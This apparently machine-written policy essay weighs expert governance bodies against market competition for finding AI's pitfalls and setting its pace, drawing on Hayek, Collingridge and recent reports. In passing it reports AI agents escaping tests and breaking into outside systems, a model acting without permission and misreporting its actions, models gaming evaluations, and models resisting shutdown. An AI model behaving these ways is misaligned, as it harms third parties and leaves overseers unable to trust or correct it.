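# Expert governance bodies or market competition: which would better find the pitfalls of AI and set its pace?

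## The two institutions and the two tasks they are compared on

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) release systems whose faults they only partly know. In response, a society can set up a body of experts to examine the technology, with or without the power to hold it back. Or it can leave firms free to build and sell, and rely on customers, rivals, courts and journalists to expose what goes wrong. Most countries mix the two, and the argument is over which should prevail when they conflict.

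That argument intensified in 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies whose agents did this. Politicians from both main US parties backed limits on development. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the Trump administration's former AI czar, said the companies should manage the risks themselves, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

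### A range on each side

A governance body is an expert institution outside the AI developers that assesses AI or has authority over its development. The mildest kind is an assessing panel, which reviews evidence and advises but cannot bind anyone. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) took this approach, drawing on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, and making no policy recommendations. The United Nations also has a scientific panel. The most powerful kind is an approving body, which can block, delay or reverse the training or release of a model.

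*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lays out several options in between as steps a government could take over time. Companies would first notify the government of a planned training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. Later they would have to submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, as builders of nuclear power plants already do. Eventually they might need the regulator's approval before starting particular runs.

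*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) lists three possible gates: before training, before a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can then copy and run), and before it gives outside programmers access. Older regulators often hold more than one gate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, licenses a reactor's construction and operation separately. The number of gates matters for AI because a body that controls only release has no say over what a company trains and uses internally.

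Decentralised commercial development means many firms choosing for themselves what to build and when to release it, under general law but without prior approval. Most of these firms are small and build products on models that somebody else trained, so each can try something different at little cost. A few companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the frontier as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, so a firm must keep training to stay there. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of training a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars, growing about 3.5-fold a year, with the largest runs on course to pass $1 billion by 2027. Few firms can afford that, so "decentralised" describes the frontier only loosely. Arguments that rest on many independent trials apply much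 better to the small firms.

### Finding pitfalls and setting the pace

A pitfall is a way an AI system causes or could cause serious harm that its developers did not intend. Some of that harm falls on the firm and its customers, who have good reason to complain. The rest is external harm, which falls on other people. Discovery means both noticing a pitfall and informing those who can act on it. Pace is how quickly more capable AI is developed and put to use.

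An institution can do one of these jobs without the other. A panel may find many pitfalls but have no influence on pace, while a government that rationed computer chips would set the pace without finding any pitfalls. Pace includes both how fast AI is developed and how fast it is put to use. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which slowed use, and separately paused training of its most advanced models, which slowed development (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*).

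Both tasks depend on how people learn about a technology's harms. They can learn by use, where more deployment teaches them more, or by waiting, where they learn from research and the passage of time without further deployment. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions, an example of learning by use. They also cite an experiment in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, yet scored about as well as others on standard tests. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only in deployment. The second study supports this less strongly than the first, because researchers found the fault by experiment, with a better test and no public launch.

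To discover a pitfall, somebody has to notice a sign of trouble, understand what causes it and how bad it could get, and disclose it to people who can do something about it. Strictly speaking, discovery is complete once those people know, but the knowledge is of little use unless they act on it, so the comparison has to follow each pitfall through to the action. Response time runs from the first evidence of a pitfall to an effective correction.

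Events in the summer of 2026 show how the steps are connected. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic then reviewed its own security tests and found that its models had reached the internet and compromised three organisations. Anthropic had missed this until its rival's disclosure gave it a reason to look. It attributed the problem to a misunderstanding with its testing partner about internet access rather than a deliberate escape, an explanation that calls for a different repair from OpenAI's.

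An institution that does well at one step can still fail at the next. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), tobacco companies learned from their own research that cigarettes caused cancer, then funded decades of denial. Slow disclosure can do similar damage even when nobody conceals anything. The Korea Times reported that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June 2026 and that the government learned of it in September, through an email to a public mailbox. An assessing panel tends to publish readily but has trouble noticing problems, because developers hold much of the relevant information (training data, problems during development, results of internal tests).

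### Why timing troubles both institutions

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem now named after him. Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms show, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the later difficulty to constituencies of firms and users that form around a technology, adjust to it and defend it.

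A governance body faces the dilemma directly. If it judges a model before release, it has little evidence, and if it waits for more, it must confront an established industry. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Commercial development faces it too, because firms learn about a model by releasing it, and release makes customers depend on it. A company cannot easily withdraw a model that its customers have built into hospitals and banks, so the market gives up some control over a model in order to learn about it.

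Collingridge criticised both competition and experts. Genus and Stirling report his view that competition narrows the options, because rivals race to perfect one line of development and stop exploring others. He also thought experts were over-optimistic, too technical and too close to the large organisations that commission them. One example is Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings set a wrong threshold for safe exposure.

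He proposed favouring technologies whose mistakes are easy to reverse, and distrusting those with long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure. Frontier models have at least the last three of these traits. However, a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, while nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. How severe the dilemma is may therefore depend as much on how a model is released as on who decides.

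Collingridge did not think this tension insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives reasons from experience to agree. Societies have controlled risks well when a new technology did harm by familiar mechanisms, as with most air pollutants, and when engineers could build precautions into equipment and routines, as in aviation. They have done worse with newly identified mechanisms of harm, risks that depend on how people behave, and diffuse, loosely defined capabilities. General-purpose AI looks worryingly similar to these harder cases.

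The pacing problem is a separate difficulty, though writers often treat the two as one. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as when "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". It would remain even if everyone knew the harms from the start, because legislatures, agencies and courts take years to act.

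*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011) attributes this gap to laws written as if the world will stand still and to a slowdown in the institutions that revise them. In 1990, for example, the US Congress gave states with bad air a graduated list of duties based on the ozone standard then in force. When the Environmental Protection Agency changed the standard seven years later, the list stopped making sense and extensive litigation followed. Similarly, some governments wrote AI rules that apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and developers then found they could improve models by using more computing power when the models run.

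*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies both ideas to AI policy and treats them as problems for lawmakers. The pacing problem also weakens the market. Commercial development relies on general law to make firms pay for external harm, and Bengio and colleagues find it uncertain whether existing liability law can do that for AI, where harm is hard to trace to a design choice and responsibility is shared among developers, deployers and users. If courts take years to settle this, the main legal check on careless firms will also come late.

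### Two kinds of error

Either institution can make a false approval, which means letting through something harmful, or a false delay, which means holding back something beneficial. A firm that launches a dangerous model has made a false approval, just as a regulator that licensed it has.

False approval is usually easier to see than false delay because it leaves victims, a date and a product to blame. Most people hurt by a false delay never learn that anything would have helped them. Electricity roughly illustrates how uneven attention can be. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 killed about 35 people at once, with some 4,000 later cancer deaths projected, while coal-fired power in the United States killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. If fear of reactors kept coal plants running, false delay caused some of the coal deaths,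 though they would not be recorded that way. The article uses the comparison only to show how well operators have managed nuclear risk. Attributing coal deaths to false delay goes further and assumes that the missing reactors would have replaced coal.

How visible an error is also depends on the institution. The public blames officials for approving a harmful product but seldom for delaying a useful one. Firms quickly see the sales they lose to delay, while part of the harm from a false approval falls on people outside the firm. One would expect regulators to lean towards delay and firms towards approval, but it takes evidence to show how far they lean.

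### Three cases on the border

To place an organisation on one side or the other, it helps to ask who can say no, and to whom that person answers.

The UK AI Security Institute, a state body founded in 2023, tests frontier models, in some cases before release. It is a governance body, near the advisory end of the range. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that the institute "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when its assessment differs from the company's.

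Even the institute's access to models has been unreliable. The Trump administration blocked testers outside the United States from frontier models for a time, and the institute had resumed testing by October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. That month the British AI minister urged companies not to release systems they could not control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, responded that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported. The Ada Lovelace Institute had already called for a regulator with such powers in July, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). This arrangement mixes governance and the market, because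 public experts may find a problem while a private firm decides whether to release the system. This report therefore counts the public institute's findings for governance and the release decision for the market.

A company's internal safety team is part of commercial development, however sincere its members are. For example, OpenAI itself decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar"; it sometimes acted without permission and was not always honest about what it had done.

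Yet two states negotiated the terms under which OpenAI's internal safety committee can stop a model. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions, by the count in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). One of them lets the committee require measures up to halting a release, as *The end of OpenAI’s nonprofit era* describes. The committee's chair may not sit on the for-profit company's board, and the Delaware attorney general receives advance notice of significant governance changes, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

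The last case is a body that industry funds and the law empowers. An example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority in the United States, a private non-profit organisation that is funded by fees from brokerage firms, can fine or expel them, and answers to the federal securities regulator. It counts as a governance body because no single firm can overrule it. The case is borderline because industry funding raises the risk of capture, in which an industry steers the regulator meant to oversee it.

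Governments and firms can also cross the line between the two institutions informally. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that in June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. The request in effect made the government an approving body. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with employee-like access, crosses the line in the other direction.

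### What to measure

The two institutions can be compared on measures that neither wins by definition. The first is which pitfalls each one finds, weighted by severity because a long list of trivial faults is easy to compile. The second is how soon it finds them, counted from the first evidence rather than from the press release. The third is who learns of a pitfall, since a finding that stays inside one company leaves its rivals and the public exposed. The fourth is what anyone does about it, and a purely advisory body will struggle on this measure.

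The remaining measure is the benefits forgone, which is the hardest to estimate. GPT-6.1 Astra had faults, but Jain told CBS News that it was less likely than earlier models to give up when a task got difficult. Users went without that improvement while OpenAI held the model back, and no incident report will record what it would have been worth to them.

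## The case for markets, premise by premise

The argument for leaving decisions to competing firms comes mainly from Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist who wrote against central planning in the mid-twentieth century. He was thinking of factories, wages and raw materials. People who want firms to develop AI without prior approval still use his reasoning, but not all of it applies to AI.

### Knowledge that nobody holds whole

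In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) wrote that all economic activity involves planning, and that the dispute is whether one authority should plan for everybody or many people should each plan for themselves. He thought the better arrangement was whichever made fuller use of what people know, and that which one did so depended on the kind of knowledge.

Hayek argued that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot" because much of the knowledge that matters is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper, for example, knows which steamers will sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of an opportunity that will be gone next week. Statistics average out such details, so a central board cannot take direct account of them. Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, which consists of general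 rules, but choosing those experts well would still be a problem.

That person still needs some information about the rest of the economy, which prices supply. Suppose a source of tin fails, or somebody finds a new use for the metal. The price rises, users economise, some switch to substitutes, and the makers of those substitutes adjust too, though hardly any of them know why tin became scarce.

Hayek's earlier essay dealt mainly with knowledge that people already have. *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), the English translation of a 1968 lecture, describes competition as a way to find facts that would otherwise "remain unknown or at least would not be used". People discover which goods are scarce, and even which things are goods, only as they try to sell them. Much of a person's skill is what other writers call tacit, an ability to spot certain conditions. People could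 not list what this skill consists of for a government agency, and they can use it well only when the market shows what others want.

Hayek conceded that nobody can check how much competition has missed, because we would not need competition if we already knew what it would find. At most, he argued, we can verify that societies relying on competition do better than others. He also insisted on comparing the market with real alternatives rather than with perfection. One of those alternatives was an economy where only people the authorities permit may produce a good. A body that had to approve frontier models would come close to that.

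### The argument applied to AI

Applied to AI, Hayek's reasoning gives four premises:

1. People who use AI systems meet failures that no panel would have imagined.
2. Firms gain by finding and fixing those failures, because customers can leave.
3. Rival designs are experiments run in parallel, so one firm may try what another overlooks.
4. Firms drop bad bets, because the losses fall on whoever made them.

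If all four premises hold, commercial development should find pitfalls faster than a governance body could. It should also set a tolerable pace, since firms will slow down where faults cost them money.

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), technology policy analyst Adam Thierer turns this way of thinking into a rule that governments should allow experiments by default and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict them. He argues that people learn from mistakes, and that a policy built around worst cases prevents the best outcomes. In a later book, excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), he wrote that governments should generally consider innovations "innocent until proven guilty". R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarizes the approach for AI as allowing experiments unless the technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted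 laws to deal with specific abuses.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, also oppose prior restriction, but for different reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose effects took decades to spread. They doubt that anyone can establish AI's risks before deployment, so they favour resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when harm occurs. Against phishing, for example, they would strengthen email filters and browser protections. They would not rely on a model refusing to write persuasive emails, because it cannot distinguish marketing from fraud.

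Narayanan and Kapoor oppose requiring licences to build powerful models. They argue that licensing would concentrate the technology in a few firms and leave everyone else unprepared when a model leaked. But they do want incident reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Their argument is a reason not to have a body that approves models, but their proposals would still leave plenty of work for a panel that assesses them.

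### What users notice

The premise about users is the strongest of the four. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to chat for so long. They also describe a commercial tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions relied partly on treatment having already begun.

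The chatbot failure supports the premise more strongly than the sepsis tool failure does, because only some pitfalls need large numbers of users to expose them. It took users to reveal what the chatbot did in long conversations, but a competent statistician with access to the sepsis tool's list of inputs might have caught the fault before any hospital bought it.

Hayek's 1968 lecture draws a distinction that helps to sort the pitfalls of AI. He contrasted science, which looks for general regularities, with competition, which finds particular and temporary circumstances. On his terms, experts have a fair claim to the regularities, such as a model's tendency to lie under pressure, which a laboratory can study. But if the night staff at a particular hospital have stopped checking the model's answers, they or their patients will be the first to know.

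Users also miss harms they cannot trace to a product. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that when a car or an aircraft fails, people can usually attribute the harm to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Research on the harms of social media, by contrast, remains inconclusive and contested. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A defender of markets can fairly reply that a panel would struggle with diffuse harms too, and that many outsiders with different concerns are more likely than a panel to come across one. But to confirm the harm, those outsiders may need data that only the firm holds.

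### What firms gain by fixing faults, and by keeping quiet

Hayek marveled that buyers of tin could respond correctly to a higher price without knowing why it had risen. With AI's pitfalls, however, people need to know the cause. If customers leave a chatbot, its rivals can see the lost sales but can't tell whether customers disliked the price, the tone or leaks of private data. The lost sales still give somebody a reason to find out, so the market can find pitfalls as long as the harm reduces sales.

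Market prices often fail to reflect the harm AI does, because a price reflects only the harms that somebody pays for. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) includes competition and property rights among the conditions that Hayek's price mechanism depends on. A fraudster can use an AI tool to clone the voice of someone who never bought it, and that person can't put pressure on the firm by taking their business elsewhere. Suppose a fault will do $10 million of harm, of which $1 million falls on the firm through lost business, and a repair costs $2 million. The repair would prevent harm worth five times its cost, but the firm would lose $1 million by making it.

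Witt (2013) argues more broadly, in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, that the speed of discovery does not by itself prove that competition serves the common good, because innovation has unpredictable consequences. This is an objection to defenders of free markets who cite that speed as proof.

Even a firm that repairs a fault may prefer to tell nobody, because disclosure can hurt its sales, help plaintiffs and let rivals learn from the fault for free. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a general form of this problem, in which what each person learns adds to a common stock of knowledge. Learners ignore the benefit to everyone else, so they make less effort than would be best for all. Firms that test their own models are in much the same position. Anthropic, for instance, went back to its own security tests because of a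 disclosure by OpenAI, which it received for free.

Economic theory also offers a more hopeful argument, that buyers who know a firm is withholding test results will assume the worst. Firms with good results therefore publish them, then firms with middling results publish to avoid being mistaken for the worst, and eventually only the worst stay silent. This requires buyers to know that the results exist. With AI, they often cannot tell whether a developer tested for a particular fault, and a developer that expects bad results may prefer not to test.

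Defenders of markets reply that a firm does not control everything people learn about it. Rivals, independent researchers and journalists all gain by exposing a fault, and employees can talk. This is a real check on faults that outsiders can detect. But exposing faults visible only in training records or internal tests depends heavily on employees, and the protection they need comes from law rather than competition.

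### Liability and insurance as a price for harm

Law can correct part of the price system. In the example above, $9 million of the harm falls on outsiders. If courts make the firm pay for all of it, the $2 million repair saves the firm money, and nobody in government needs to know about the fault in advance. This is why serious defenders of markets usually want strong liability law.

Liability solves this problem only if victims can trace the harm, sue and win. If only a tenth of the outsiders' losses lead to payment, the firm expects to pay $0.9 million. With its own $1 million in losses, the total is $1.9 million, and leaving the fault alone is again cheaper than fixing it. Courts could in principle multiply the damages to make up for the cases that never reach them. But no firm can pay more than it owns, so liability works far better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes.

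Insurance turns what a firm might later owe for harm into a premium it pays now. An insurer that expects more claims from one system than from another can charge more for it, require tests or refuse cover. It also sees claims from many customers, so it may notice a pattern that no single customer could. The insurer is in effect a private panel of experts with its own money at stake, which makes it the market's best alternative to a public panel.

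In 2025 and 2026 many insurers moved to limit their coverage of AI losses instead. Their policies had long covered such losses without mentioning AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, cyber policies could cover data breaches involving AI, and policies for technology companies could cover software errors. Then Verisk, whose standard forms US insurers rely on heavily, wrote optional clauses, effective in January 2026, that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The definition covers any machine-learning model that can create content or responses, including text, images and code (Big "I", *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). The law firm Jones Day (2026) told policyholders to expect potentially widespread adoption of the clauses, but said cyber or property policies may still cover some losses.

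The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with what it calls an "absolute" exclusion, meant for policies that cover managers and professionals. According to the trade magazine Rough Notes, the exclusion applies even to a failure to detect AI content that somebody else produced. AIG, Chubb, Great American and QBE have also drafted restrictions. In the United States, state insurance commissioners often have to approve such changes. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, cites a press report that commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of the requests to exclude AI damages from corporate policies. CSIS describes insurance as the country's most important de facto regulator of AI deployment, and says it is "regulating by withdrawal".

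If insurers charged more to cover riskier models, buyers would learn which models to avoid. A blanket exclusion doesn't give them that information, because it treats careful and careless developers alike. It does shift the loss onto the businesses that use AI, and a bank or hospital facing an uninsured loss may press its supplier harder than an injured stranger could, though that pressure reaches the developers of frontier models only indirectly.

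Insurers' retreat from AI risks may not last. S&P Global reports that a start-up called Testudo wants to insure generative AI risks early, and Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a prediction that some insurers will charge extra to cover AI instead of excluding it. To set those premiums well, insurers need a record of claims, which builds up only as people suffer losses. For rare and very large harms, that record will come too late to be much use.

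Courts had decided little by then. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product for some of them, which opened the way to the strict rules for defective goods. The parties agreed in January 2026 to settle, which leaves other firms without a final ruling they could use to estimate what a similar failure would cost them.

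Narayanan and Kapoor add that the threat of lawsuits can discourage useful products. They also give an example of regulation helping an industry. After the US Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly.

### Parallel experiments and shared blind spots

The value of rival designs depends on how different they are. Suppose five firms each have a 50 per cent chance of missing a certain flaw. If their chances are independent, all five will miss it about 3 per cent of the time. If they work so similarly that they miss the same things, all five will miss it 50 per cent of the time, as often as a single firm would.

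Frontier developers' experiments are probably only partly independent, since they draw on much the same public text and published methods. Collingridge likewise complained that rivals race to perfect one line of development. Small firms offer more variety, but many build on the same few models and inherit their faults. For some faults, a thousand products built on three models amount to only three experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reliance on a few models to the 2000s, when computer worms spread because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

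Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, show mathematically how a loss of variety can damage learning. In their model, each person starts with an independent, imperfect observation of an unknown quantity, then repeatedly averages what others believe. An AI system trains on these beliefs and feeds a summary back to everyone. If it updates too quickly, it treats its own earlier output as new evidence, and no broad range of training weights reliably improves what people end up believing. Several local systems, each trained on the beliefs of people who know a particular topic, do improve learning. Replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. The model covers beliefs rather than safety tests, but counting the same evidence twice is a danger in both.

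Defenders of markets can reply that a single approving body has a single set of tests, so everyone misses whatever those tests miss. Narayanan and Kapoor add that when only a few companies can build the best models, only their researchers have the deep access that safety work needs. This is probably the strongest argument against one central approver, but it is almost as strong against a market with three suppliers.

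### Bad bets and second chances

Competition weeds out bad bets when the people who made them bear the loss and everyone else survives to learn from it. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* relies on this premise when it argues that an entrepreneur who bets wrong loses his own capital, whereas a society that dismantles its price system makes an irreversible bet for everyone. With AI, a firm can be the one making the irreversible bet for everyone. If it publishes the weights of a model able to help make a biological weapon, it risks far more than its own capital and cannot take the weights back.

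Thierer allows for such cases. He writes that governments rightly restrict bazookas and uranium, and that precaution might make sense where harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. But "highly probable" and "immediate" are hard conditions to apply to a new kind of model. Bazookas meet them because everyone knows what bazookas do. With a new kind of model, the evidence that a catastrophe is probable might have to come from the trial that precaution would prevent, so the exception, read strictly, will seldom apply in time.

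Thierer would answer that a looser test stops almost everything, since anyone can imagine a catastrophe. He quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's warning that steps to avert one catastrophe can create risks of another. The disagreement is therefore about how much evidence should shift the burden of proof when the possible harm is permanent. Thierer wants officials to weigh costs against benefits case by case. For a catastrophe, that means multiplying its probability by the harm it would do and comparing the result with the benefits of going ahead.

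Narayanan and Kapoor reject that calculation for AI. They argue that there are no similar past events from which to work out the probability, and that forecasters' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. This undermines confident reassurance as much as confident predictions of disaster. They prefer policies that help whichever view is right, such as early warning systems and better defences.

They also doubt that AI failures will often leave no second chance. Organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at lesser work, so a reckless system should fail early, before it can do much harm. The break-ins of 2026 weaken this reply somewhat, because they happened before any customer had decided to trust the agents with anything. Still, the companies did get the chance to learn from them, as we would expect after most failures if the reply is right.

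### Whether powerful AI weakens Hayek's argument

Hayek's case rests on knowledge being hard to move and hard for one mind to process, and AI may change both. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) examine the consequences in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, using a model of a company with a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. Contracts cannot cover everything that might happen, so whoever owns a café has more bargaining power when the parties divide the proceeds, and therefore more reason to put in effort beforehand.

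Ownership by headquarters allows coordination, which multiplies the value of a manager's effort by a factor λ of at least 1. Ownership by the manager gives her something to fall back on, a fraction α of the value of her effort that she could realise alone. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, her reward for extra effort is proportional to λ/6 under central ownership and to 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership. Headquarters itself always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés. Central ownership is therefore sure to do better when

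λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could realise a fifth of the value on their own, coordination would have to raise the value of effort by more than 60 per cent.

Now suppose each café is worthless without its manager's knowledge of local tastes, and that she cannot pass this knowledge on. Headquarters gains nothing from owning a second café without that café's manager, so central ownership weakens the managers' incentives without strengthening those of headquarters. Local ownership then always does better, which is Hayek's conclusion stated as a theorem. If AI can record the knowledge and pass it on, the earlier inequality applies again.

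Processing power matters too. When headquarters can handle only K of N cafés, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and the same α of one fifth, doubling K from five to ten halves the threshold, from about 2.5 to about 1.2.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early evidence consistent with this. Walmart moved decisions about stock from its stores to its headquarters, and the four largest US retailers raised their share of sales from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. This is evidence that big firms displace small ones, but not that a public body would choose better than a firm. A public body would also gain from the same tools only if developers handed over what they know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people on the spot keep an advantage in periods of turbulence and in rare situations with little data, though they expect the second advantage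 to shrink. The pitfalls of new AI systems often arise in those conditions.

They describe the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2023 essay, *Would AI-Enabled Centralized Control Work?*, as close in spirit to their own. His later model with Kong and Ozdaglar also complicates Hayek's view. Hayek saw general knowledge as the experts' strength. In the model, it builds up as a by-product when ordinary people work out their own problems. AI agents that give accurate personal advice spare people that effort. If the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut their effort, the shared stock of general knowledge eventually vanishes, even though the advice stays good. If noticing an AI system's mistakes takes the same kind of effort, heavy reliance on agents would also weaken the premise that users find the failures.

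Cosmos Institute has two replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. The first is that tacit knowledge is hard to record. This claim has been getting weaker, since the philosopher Michael Polanyi used driving as an example of such knowledge, and the institute concedes that cars now drive themselves. The second reply, from Hayek's 1968 lecture, is better. Much of the knowledge a planner needs does not exist until people compete and trade, so it cannot be recorded beforehand. For example, Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Sony's co-founder, Akio Morita, launched the Walkman anyway in 1979, and people came to want it partly because it was available.

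How people will come to rely on a new AI system, or cheat with it, depends partly on their having it, so data from before its release cannot fully predict these pitfalls. Somebody therefore has to let people use a system before all its faults can appear, but it does not follow that the developer alone should decide how many people use it, or how soon.

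## The case for expert authority, premise by premise

In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt doubts that developers racing each other will take enough care when most of the possible harm would fall on society at large. Kolt wants regulators to prepare for such harms and give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

Even if Kolt is right about the market, experts might do no better. The case for giving them authority needs four premises:

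1. Experts can recognise serious harms before they happen.
2. They can obtain the information they need.
3. They are independent of the people they judge.
4. They will use their authority at the right moments.

A panel that only assesses AI can do useful work if the first two premises hold and people trust it. A body that approves AI needs all four premises to hold, because its mistakes bind everyone.

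### What two panels collected

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is the first product of a body that the General Assembly created in 2025. The panel's 40 members serve for three years. Its job is to synthesise existing research without prescribing policy. It first met in March 2026 and published the report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online.

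The panel's main finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that some already disobey them. It also listed questions researchers cannot yet answer, such as how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic, or whether existing AI rules work.

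Nearly all of this is other people's research. For example, Nigatu and colleagues found in a 2025 study that translation software for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "smallpox" into "syphilis". It also mistranslated a statement that patients had received intravenous antibiotics, replacing antibiotics with insecticides. The panel reported these findings. In a United Nations press release, an official described what the panel had put on record as "independently verified". But the panel had three months and a mandate to synthesise, so it is unlikely to have rerun many tests.

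The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, works in a similar way. More than 30 people write it, outside specialists read early drafts, and then government nominees, companies and civil society groups comment, but the writers have the final say. The 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and it has 1,451 references. In it, Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could escape notice before release. They also reported that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because the companies' own testing could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons.

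Collecting evidence is still part of discovery, because it brings pitfalls to the attention of the people who can act on them. According to a count cited by the UN panel, 118 countries take no part in the main discussions of AI governance, and few of their ministers will read 1,451 papers. A synthesis can also expose gaps that no single study would. The panel surveyed more than 40 types of governance instrument and found that few of them measure their real-world effects.

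The drawback of expert reports is that they lag behind the field. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of such tasks doubled every four to seven months. If that trend held, by July 2026 agents could finish tasks that take a person between one and nearly two hours. The team behind the safety report had already issued an interim update in 2025 because it thought the field moves too fast for one annual report, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

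### Whether experts saw the harms coming

Bengio told Transformer that several concerns were "only theoretical until this year", and that early signs of deception and cheating had since appeared in frontier models. Resistance to shutdown is an older example. In *Corrigibility* (2015), a paper that the UN panel cites, Nate Soares and colleagues argued that an agent pursuing a goal would tend to resist shutdown, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. In laboratory experiments since then, models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Theorists had predicted this failure years before any system could show it, and so before any customer could have reported it.

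We would need to weigh such successes against failed predictions, but nobody kept a full list. General warnings are also hard to act on. On 1 July the UN panel warned about agents that break instructions, and that same month OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The panel was right about the kind of failure, but preventing this break-in required knowing which test environment had a security flaw.

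Kolt accepts that nobody can reliably forecast "unknown unknowns". He concludes that regulators should try a range of unrelated strategies and keep experimenting, so that one mistaken assumption does not defeat them all. That is fairly close to Hayek's distrust of a single plan, although Kolt argues for more regulation.

### What 272 experts agreed on

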